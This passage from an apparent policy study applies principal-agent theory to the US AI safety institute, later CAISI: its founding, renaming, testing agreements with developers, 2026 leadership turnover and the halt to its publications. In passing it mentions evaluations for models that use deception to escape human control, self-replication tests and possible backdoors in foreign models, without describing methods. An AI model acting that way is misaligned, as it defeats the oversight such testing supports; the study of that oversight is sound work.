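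The same data allow a rough check of the spatial models. Seventeen of the 30 agencies had positions between those of the median members of the House and the Senate, which gave them some protection from being overruled by legislation.

The study depends on executives' perceptions. Clinton and colleagues reply that executives who think Congress is powerful probably act accordingly, which makes the belief partly true. A more serious limitation is that the data come from a single Congress, facing a president of the other party in his second term. Committees might coordinate better, or care less, under a president of their own party.

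Every American agency answers to at least four congressional committees, one for legislation and one for spending in each chamber. So even a very small evaluation body has enough overseers that each can leave oversight to the others.

### Which agencies last

David Lewis examined American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003). He found that those designed to be insulated from presidential control tended to last longer, as one would expect from Horn and Shepsle's argument.

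However, founders don't insulate agencies at random. A coalition strong enough to win a fixed term or an independent board for its agency may also be strong enough to defend the agency later, so the agency's survival may be due to the coalition rather than the design. Survival is also a crude measure of whether an agency keeps to its mandate. An agency can keep its staff and budget but stop doing the work its founders cared about, and it would still count as a success in a study of survival.

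*When Presidents Limit Bureaucratic Power*, by Lowande and Salinas-Muñiz, uses archives and interviews with former officials to study restrictions on abortion in American foreign aid, an issue on which presidents of the two parties moved far apart. As polarization grew, presidents expected larger policy losses in the future and created new ways to oversee the aid agency, even though a successor from the other party could use the same tools. Presidents who expect to lose power might be expected to insulate an agency instead. Better oversight reduced the information gap for every principal.

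Judging by the published record alone, presidents seem to have got what they wanted from the agency, but the archived internal papers record changes they sought and failed to get. Foreign aid for abortion is an unusually polarized subject, and presidents may not bother to build new oversight for a subject that few voters follow.

Tight presidential control can also weaken an agency. Bednar (2025) argues that as control increases, an agency may struggle to hire expert and experienced staff, which leaves the president with an obedient but less capable agency. Bednar makes a legal argument and does not measure the effect, but the argument is particularly relevant to AI testing, where qualified people can often earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

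### European agencies and their overseers

In the European Union, it is often hard to say who the principal is. Renaud Dehousse argued in 2008 that delegation there needs a model with several principals, because the Commission, the Council of member states and the Parliament compete for influence over executive work. Each is wary of a new agency that might strengthen the others, and the agency's design results from their rivalry. On Dehousse's account, an awkward governing board may be what it takes to get the three institutions to agree, whereas a model with one principal would treat it as a poor solution to a control problem. Dehousse interprets how EU institutions developed and doesn't estimate how much influence each of them has.

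European researchers have also questioned the assumption that principals want to oversee. *Predicting public sector accountability* (Schillemans and Busuioc, 2015) reviewed research on public accountability and concluded that the problem is often uninterested overseers rather than a drifting agent. Agencies frequently reported on their work, but the overseers who were supposed to question them took little interest. This problem, called forum drift, can look like agency misconduct from outside because in both cases nobody corrects the agency's work. Adding reporting duties won't help if nobody reads the existing reports.

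*Why do public agencies seek accountability* (2023) brings together studies of agencies, municipalities and social service providers that voluntarily adopted accountability practices. A simple principal-agent model does not easily explain this behavior, since an agency that benefits from knowing more than its overseers has an incentive to withhold information.

Overseers who do take an interest in an agency may want different things from it. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of agencies in seven countries for *Conflictual Accountability*. Where the heads faced conflicting demands, the survey found that principals were more controlling, agencies worked harder to build outside support, and the two had more contact. These agency heads were hardly passive, although Dixit's model implies that conflicting principals leave an agency with weak incentives.

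The survey can't establish whether the conflict or the tight control came first, since principals who control tightly may cause conflict as well as react to it. It also relies on agency heads' reports about themselves. Surveys of this kind do reach many agency heads. Schillemans and others, in a related article on how accountable these heads feel, had 498 responses from Australia, the UK and five other European countries, a response rate of 45 percent. But those heads run agencies with some autonomy from their ministry, which an evaluation body inside a ministry may lack.

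The number of overseers may matter less than whether their demands conflict. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) argue in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* that conflicting demands are the main problem, and that they can come from different overseers or from a single one. A minister who wants both fast publication and no embarrassment for industry can put staff in the same position as two ministers who each want one of those things.

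Publicly owned companies are a simpler case, because their owners usually want roughly the same service. In *Multiple principals, multiple problems*, Voorn, Genugten and Thiel (2019) treat joint ownership as several collective action problems at once, in which the organization must balance the competing interests of those it serves. They set out a research agenda, which Voorn and van Genugten (2021) followed with case studies of six Dutch companies owned jointly by municipalities. They found owners free-riding by leaving supervision to others, as Gailmard's model predicts, but also found duplicated supervision and lobbying. Six companies are too few to show how common either problem is.

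### Autonomy through reputation

Most of these studies treat having several principals as a problem, but in Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter's account, it can be an opportunity for the agency. His book *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) compares three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won new programs and considerable freedom in running them, while the Interior Department largely failed to. Presidents and Congresses had formal power over all three, so formal power alone can't explain the difference.

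Carpenter attributes an agency's autonomy to its reputation. An agency is autonomous in this sense when politicians let it act as it chooses even though they would have preferred something else. It gains this autonomy by becoming known, among groups that politicians care about, for doing something that no other organization does as well. The Post Office, for example, had the support of farmers, reformers and businesses when it pushed for better rural services. An agency whose supporters come from both parties and several industries is difficult for any one politician to overrule.

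In the spatial model, a good reputation makes redirecting the agency more damaging to a president. If the principals disagree, the agency can also turn to the one who likes its work to block the other. Having several principals then gives the agency more freedom, as long as none of them can easily act alone. Carpenter's later book on the Food and Drug Administration, *Reputation and Power* (2010), extends the argument to an agency whose scientific standing gave it great influence over drug companies.

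Kim (2005) argues in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process* that politicians can control an agency to some extent while it maneuvers strategically within their limits, so more control need not mean less autonomy. This also helps explain Wood's two results, in which agencies responded to politicians but one with resources and zeal kept much of its freedom.

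An agency that nobody interferes with may have earned deference, or it may already be doing what its principals want. To tell these apart, Carpenter looked for cases in which politicians wanted something else but gave way, which takes a lot of archival work. This approach also risks picking famous successes and then finding a reputation to explain them, though Carpenter reduces that risk by including the Interior Department.

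Reputation probably protects an AI evaluation body less than it protects a postal service. The agencies Carpenter studied had decades to build their networks, and millions of people used the mail. An evaluation body's audience consists mostly of developers, researchers and security officials. They could come to respect it within a few years, but few of them can punish a minister at an election. Secrecy limits the audience further, because outsiders can't value tests they never hear about.

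### Measuring influence over a small, young and secretive body

Most of these studies measure responsiveness, or whether an agency changed its behavior after a principal acted. Measuring drift also requires evidence of what the founders, the current principals and the staff each wanted. Some of the usual measures are unavailable for an evaluation body, and others need changing.

| Measure | What it requires | Use for an AI evaluation body |
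|---|---|---|
| Output before and after an event | Many comparable outputs over several years | Too few for statistics, but the dates of individual changes are useful |
| Narrow election wins and losses | Many similar bodies under different governments | Not feasible with so few national bodies |
| Staff survey | Enough respondents to protect anonymity | Difficult in small bodies; interviews are more realistic |
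| Ideological scale | Staff views on issues that legislators voted on | Weak, since testing priorities may not follow party lines |
| Survival of the agency | Many agencies over decades | Too early, but changes to names, tasks and hosts are visible |
| Internal papers and interviews | Access to orders, drafts and rejected plans | The best evidence of disagreement, though often years late |

Secrecy can make output counts misleading. Suppose a body runs ten tests in a quarter and publishes eight reports. A new minister then stops most publication, and the next quarter the body runs twelve tests and publishes one report. A researcher who counts reports will conclude that the work collapsed, when it grew by a fifth. Researchers therefore need to record tests and publications separately. If the number of tests is secret, a drop in reports is evidence only about disclosure.

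Small agencies are hard to survey even when staff are willing to talk. Because of confidentiality agreements, Clinton and colleagues could use some answers only from agencies with more than ten respondents. In a body with a few dozen employees, a job title and one opinion may be enough to identify someone. Interviews avoid part of this problem, but people who left on bad terms are often the most willing to speak, so a claim from one side needs support from a document or a witness on the other side.

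Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, contrast research that treats an agency as a single unit with research that follows the individuals inside it. They prefer the second approach because its mechanisms are clear and can be verified. Following individuals is hard in a department of 50,000 people but quite feasible in an evaluation body, because it is small. The arrival of three biologists there may explain a change in testing better than any instruction from a minister. Many of the staff also published research before they joined, which gives some idea of what they would choose to work on.

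Oversight often leaves a public record even where testing doesn't. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* separates oversight into three parts: the agency gives an account, the overseer asks questions and passes judgment, and consequences may follow. More of one doesn't necessarily mean more of the others. One committee can receive long reports that it never discusses, while another can hold fierce hearings that change nothing. A count that combines all three parts would make both committees look like active overseers, although neither has made the agency do anything differently.

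## The founding, renaming and testing agreements of the US institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department issued a press release announcing a US AI safety institute to help with the department's share of the work under the order. Congress passed no law creating the institute or defining its job, so the Trump administration was able to change that job somewhat in 2025 with another press release.

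### A mandate without a statute

In Section 4.1 of his order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden told the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to produce guidelines for safe AI development within 270 days. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The section doesn't mention an institute. Biden separately told the Energy Department to build its own tools for testing models, so he never intended NIST to be the only federal tester.

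Section 4.2 dealt with developers and relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It told the commerce secretary to make companies report their training plans for the most powerful models, how they protected those models against theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the secretary chose another threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the companies would run the red-team tests themselves, and the section gave NIST no right to examine a model, so the institute needed the developers' permission even while the order was in force.

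The institute's founding text is a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Under it, the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was attending an AI safety summit in Britain at the time, and the department promised to cooperate with the new British institute. The summit may explain why the department used a press release, since a statute would have taken far longer, but it gave no such reason.

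NIST was a natural host because it had more than 120 years of experience in measurement and standards, and because companies probably found it easier to share secrets with an agency that doesn't regulate them. The arrangement also left the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, in charge. She named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce also had an AI safety consortium with about 280 members.

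Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office. On January 23, 2025, he signed a new one that called for an AI action plan and, according to NIST, a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's. Kelly announced her departure in early February. NIST's director had already left, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head.

The revocation removed the instructions that the institute existed to support, along with the secretary's duty to collect reports from developers. The secretary still controlled the department and could tell NIST what to work on. NIST also had some statutory basis for AI work in general. The notes in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* trace a section on the subject to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, almost three years before the institute existed. The act could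 therefore support the institute's work but couldn't protect it as an organization. The institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the companies' consent and could outlast the order.

In Horn and Shepsle's terms, the founders chose a body that responds to whoever holds office. They may have had little choice, since a more protected body would have needed votes in Congress.

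### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The table compares the founding announcement with the new statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce.

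| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | NIST | Kept |
| Evaluations | The most advanced models | Capabilities that may pose risks to national security | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Guidelines and voluntary standards, mainly for security | Kept, with less on safety |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Absent | Dropped |
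| Researchers | Testing environments for studying emerging risks and known impacts | Absent | Dropped |
| Partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Developers, private evaluators and federal agencies | Narrowed |
| Foreign governments | Joint work with institutes in allied countries | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of international standards | Reversed in emphasis |
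| Foreign models | Absent | Capabilities and adoption of adversary systems, including possible backdoors | Added |
| Service to industry | Absent | Industry's primary contact in government for testing and research | Added |

Losing authentication was a real setback for the founders. Kelly had described it as a focus of the institute in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

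The security focus is less new than the table suggests. Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The founding announcement names none of these, but Biden's order covers all three. The order also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as models that use deception to escape human control, and companies' early reports had to include any tests for self-replication. Lutnick's examples omit these additional risks, although "such as" leaves room for them. Evaluators often run a test to find out whether a suspected risk is real, and a strict reading of "demonstrable" would rule out some of those tests.

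The role of contact point creates a different tension. A body that depends on voluntary access has good reason to be useful to companies, but the same staff must also look for faults in their products. Developers also now have an official place to take complaints.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It made CAISI part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and directed it to lead national security assessments of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The plan called for regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which could give the center's methods some legal weight even though the center has no legal powers. NIST also lists biosecurity and the government's capacity to respond to AI incidents among the plan's subjects. After July, the center had instructions from both the secretary and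 the White House, and the two sets of instructions were consistent at the time.

### The testing agreements

The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding and, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), not legally binding.

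On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also cover models before and after release, but the announcement puts much more emphasis on national security and international competition. Specialists from other agencies give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may well lead the classified ones.

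NIST added that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the Action Plan. News outlets disagree about which partnerships it meant. Tom's Hardware names the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* refers to earlier partnerships with the three new signatories. Tom's Hardware is probably right, because NIST had publicly announced the 2024 agreements. It is unclear what the renegotiation changed, because NIST's announcement contains none of the old or new terms. The companies may have accepted different tests, or the lawyers may only have replaced references to Biden's order.

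Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that its reporters checked the old address on May 11 and found an error message. The address later redirected to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about the removal. The announcement's wording survives in the notice that NIST emailed to subscribers.

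The reason for the deletion is unknown. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connects it with a fight over AI policy among the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions. The connection is plausible, but the article doesn't show who ordered the deletion. The deletion also doesn't mean that the agreements ended. In July 2026, two sources told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

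### Coalitional drift or continuity?

Observers disagreed from the start about how much Lutnick had changed the institute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a "sharp ideological divergence" from the old institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name.

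Both judgments date from the announcement, so they were predictions. Carson's group also wanted lawmakers to give the center more resources and authority, which gave it a reason to stress bipartisan support. Later accounts, based on about a year of work, suggest continuity in the testing. Tom's Hardware considered the core function largely unchanged in May 2026, and Transformer's two sources agreed. By then the center had also expanded its agreements from two developers to five. The new administration could have let the old agreements lapse if it had wanted to end the testing of American models.

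A body's mandate can change even if its tests stay the same. In the June 2025 statement, the new administration dropped authentication standards and told the center to resist foreign regulation, which Biden's officials had not asked it to do. This change is therefore coalitional drift, although it may have had only a modest effect on the tests. It shows no sign of bureaucratic drift, since the staff didn't choose the new tasks.

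The spatial model can explain how both sides could be partly right. Suppose Biden and Trump both wanted the imaginary evaluation body to spend 60 percent of its testing on national-security misuse. The change of president would then leave its tests alone, however easily either man could redirect them. Steady work on cyberattacks and biological weapons may show only that both administrations cared about them. Authentication is more informative, because the two apparently disagreed about it, and the new administration got its way. (Other parts of NIST may have continued that work, so its removal from the center's list doesn't prove that the government abandoned it.)

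The institute's names are poor evidence of whether its mandate changed. It lost some tasks in 2025, when its name also lost the word "Safety", but the second renaming, to CAISSI, followed an order to the whole executive branch. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that Trump told the branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

### Do developers act as an unofficial principal?

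Developers control what the center needs most, which is early access to models and access to versions without safeguards, though they don't appoint its head or vote on its budget. Without a company's help, government testers can use only its released models, like anyone else, usually with the safeguards on. If all five developers withdrew, the center would lose much of what makes its work valuable, which could hurt it more than a budget cut. Staff who know this might avoid a test that would embarrass a company, or raise a finding more gently.

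Companies also benefit from the arrangement, which makes them look a little like clients commissioning a service. In a release quoted by Fox Business, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing builds trust and helps the company stay ahead of criminal misuse. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute, so it doesn't depend on the American center for government testing. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company could also lobby to cut its tester's budget.

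OpenAI can prevent an early test of its own model by withholding it, but it can't make the center test a competitor's, change the task list or stop publication. Developers also can't block tests of foreign models that anyone can download, which are now an important part of the center's mandate. Their control over access to their own models could even push the center toward these foreign models, because they are easier to get.

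The government can also put pressure on companies that refuse. The day before the May agreements, the press reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models. Anthropic had even more reason to be careful. In March, the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open in May. Anthropic nevertheless kept a testing agreement with CAISI. Later that year the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the department that houses CAISI formally made the decision.

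On this evidence, developers are closer to the outsiders in Bernheim and Whinston's theory, who must bargain for influence because they have no authority. In the one negotiation with a publicly stated purpose, the agreements moved toward the secretary's priorities. Stronger evidence of developer control would be a case in which the secretary wanted a test, a company objected and the center yielded. Such a case might never become public, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence against such control.

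### The five indicators in early 2026

1. The commerce secretary could rewrite the mandate alone and had already done so. The White House could add tasks through documents such as the Action Plan. Congress could block neither without passing a law, and Transformer notes that the center's responsibilities were still not in any statute.

2. The department formally chose the center's head. Informally the White House had a veto, as the removal of Collin Burns in April showed.

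3. Congress set the center's appropriation each year. This was its strongest direct power over the center, though it bore on the amount of testing more than on the choice of tests.

4. Developers received feedback on their models, and specialists across government could see results through the TRAINS Taskforce. Neither the founding announcement nor Lutnick's list required the center to publish its findings or report to Congress. When the administration stopped publication in June, it therefore broke no rule in either text.

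5. The choice of risks and foreign models followed the executive's priorities, but the center also had work outside national security. In early 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents and worked with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, on ways to evaluate AI systems. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, also describes a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on testing models while keeping data confidential. All three would have fitted comfortably into the institute's original mandate.

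## The US center in 2026: leadership, reporting lines and the halt to publication

By November 2026, without any new law, the US center had lost two directors and largely stopped publishing, and its staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

The government has published its orders and confirmed most changes of leadership, but the accounts of who pressed for what come mainly from officials who spoke anonymously.

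| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall replaces Collin Burns as director within days | Official for Fall's selection; unnamed sources for why Burns left |
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Official |
| June 9 | Press reports an instruction to pause public reports | Unnamed sources |
| June 12–30 | Commerce restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models, then lifts the restrictions | Official acts; unnamed sources for the internal debate |
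| July 20 | Fall resigns; NIST's director becomes acting head | Official |
| August 3 | The administration finishes its framework for early access to models | Unnamed White House official |
| September 29 | Trump orders the change to "super intelligence" | Official |
| October 4 | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | Official |
| October 12 | Press reports a plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House | Unnamed White House official |
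| November 8 | Press reports that staff received a request to report there informally | Two unnamed former officials |

### Two departures in three months

In April the administration picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. He was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk the month before.

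Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, presented the episode as a change of plan. According to a note under the article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving the center. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell wrote in July that Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall. The Post's account and Mitchell's differ on whether Burns ever really held the position. They also give different impressions of who made the decision, the White House in the Post's account and Commerce in Mitchell's.

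In a statement to The Daily Signal, the department called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Fall was already an adviser to the department's deputy secretary and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. If the Post is right, the White House learned about Burns's former employer only after Commerce had chosen him, so Commerce and the White House had probably not discussed his appointment in much detail.

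On July 20 a Commerce spokesperson confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head. A department official indicated that everyone had understood Fall's appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). That account is hard to reconcile with the April statement, though departments sometimes announce temporary appointments as if they were permanent.

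Commerce officials expected to name a new director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader in November. Raman was running it alongside the rest of NIST, which probably left him little time to defend it in an argument with the White House.

### The argument over who should test

Between these two departures, the administration fought over whether the center should be the government's main tester. In April, Anthropic had given a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web reports that it found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Some national security officials concluded that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should evaluate such models before release.

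Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, coordinates cyber policy across the government from the White House. His office proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence, and Commerce officials resisted. For about a week in May, the administration's position changed almost daily. According to Lawfare, Politico reported on a Tuesday that the administration was considering having the government vet new models before release. By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation, and on Friday a lobbyist blamed factions within the White House for the lack of clarity.

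Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a third participant. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported on May 22, in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, that he had complained privately that Cairncross was moving too slowly. The White House had delayed an executive order on AI the day before. The order Trump eventually signed gave the government a smaller role than the earlier draft had, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

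Congress created Cairncross's office to solve a coordination problem among agencies. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, questioned whether it had the tools to do that for AI. The office was also a slightly odd sponsor for a new testing center, because it had taken a side in the dispute it was supposed to settle.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

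Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has three agencies lead the work on testing: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to set up the testing system and had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order does not mention the center.

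The system works in five steps:

1. The lead agencies develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. They also settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Pentagon. Commerce and NIST are not on this shorter list.
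4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The third step depends on a sentence that gives the NSA's director "such a determination" without making clear whether this means classifying individual models or setting the threshold for all of them. The law-firm commentary on Mondaq takes it to mean classifying models, which seems the more natural reading.

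The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, a developer planning to release a model to a group of banks on September 30 and to everyone on October 31 could give the government access on August 31, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would also be within the framework. Earlier drafts set 90 days, and the Mondaq commentary describes the cut as a compromise between the security and anti-regulation camps.

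Section 3 does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might therefore decline to take part, and that a narrow definition of covered models could leave out some that matter. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, so it was poorly equipped to build a testing program.

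Developers may not feel free to refuse. The Mondaq commentary predicts that the risk of national security scrutiny will make participation close to compulsory. An order from Commerce soon supported this prediction. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the last restrictions on June 30.

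Commerce used export controls for this, and the limit in Section 3 applies only to powers under that section. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, had effectively created a licensing regime. Transformer found that the center was only peripheral to the decision, although Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The testers appear to have had the relevant knowledge but little say in how officials used it.

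On August 3, an unnamed White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Later that month, another White House official told reporters that the administration was still working with industry on implementing it, according to KEYT.

### Which functions moved to other agencies

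The order gave other agencies the lead on work that overlapped with the center's, and it created some functions that nobody had performed before. It did not explicitly remove any of the center's tasks.

| Function | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced cyber capabilities | The center, with specialists from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA lead a classified process; the center keeps testing |
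| Deciding which models are "covered" | No such category | The NSA's director |
| Arranging early access for the government | The center, through voluntary testing agreements | The lead agencies design a second, voluntary route |
| Coordinating the repair of software flaws | Several existing information-sharing bodies | A new clearinghouse under the Treasury |
| Biological and chemical risks | The center and other agencies | No change under Section 3, which covers only cyber capabilities |
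| Guidelines and voluntary standards | The center and the rest of NIST | No change |

The clearest overlap is in cyber testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The center's agreements already allowed classified testing, so secrecy alone didn't require another organization. But the NSA has far more experience attacking and defending real networks, which is a good reason to give it a lead role.

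The clearinghouse is called "Gold Eagle." It coordinates security reviews and also manages access to some advanced models, which is close to what the center's agreements do. The center was not on the list of participants, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. It may still have been helping informally.

Lutnick's 2025 statement had made the center the industry's primary government contact for testing. After the order, a developer with a powerful new model had to consider the NSA and the Treasury as well as the center. In October, the center still had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA.

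### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Cairncross as one of those officials. The center could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

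The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the instruction has not become public. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the paper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. It is therefore unclear how formal the instruction was and whether it had an end date.

The halt was never quite complete. In July the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to an August letter from Representative Ro Khanna to Lutnick. The letter quotes the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the center to study these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate." Although that wording gives officials discretion over publication, the White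 House had encouraged in its plan the kind of publication that its officials were reportedly holding back.

Mitchell reports that after Commerce lifted the export controls, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The researchers may well have thought so. But if the executive stops the center from publishing, the companies it tests can still announce favorable findings and omit unfavorable ones, and outsiders can't look up how the tests worked.

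Even before June, the center had revealed little about its methods, although it had published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

Officials had linked the pause to implementing the order. The framework was reportedly complete by August 3, but the administration was still working on implementation in late August, so that reason could have applied for a while longer. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

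### Three letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote the first letter on June 26 and released it on June 30. He was its only signatory. Budd addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and sent Lutnick a copy. He asked them to let the center carry on its mission alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

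The request is mild, with no questions or deadline, and it leaves the recipients to judge what is possible. The press release, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is a little firmer in tone. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to secure infrastructure. He argued for publication mainly on competitive grounds, saying that open findings help American researchers and developers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

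On August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six officials: Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross. Their letter (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) contains nine questions, mostly about the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators asked which legal powers the administration was using, how a company could challenge a decision, and what would lead officials to impose or lift restrictions.

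In their third question, the senators asked what role each of the listed agencies, including the center, had in evaluating models. In the fourth, they asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking. They did not ask in any of the nine questions why the center had stopped publishing. They wanted Congress and the administration to build a public framework in law, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which announced the letter, also focused mostly on unpredictable restrictions.

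Khanna asked about the halt directly in an August 13 letter addressed only to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna was the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He asked for the specific justifications for removing Burns and Fall, deleting documents about the testing agreements, and blocking the center's reports. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Lutnick had until September 1 to reply.

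Khanna's premise that the White House ousted both directors is weaker than his others. He cited press reports, but Commerce had described Fall's departure as a resignation. Fall may have left under pressure, though there is less public evidence of this than in Burns's case.

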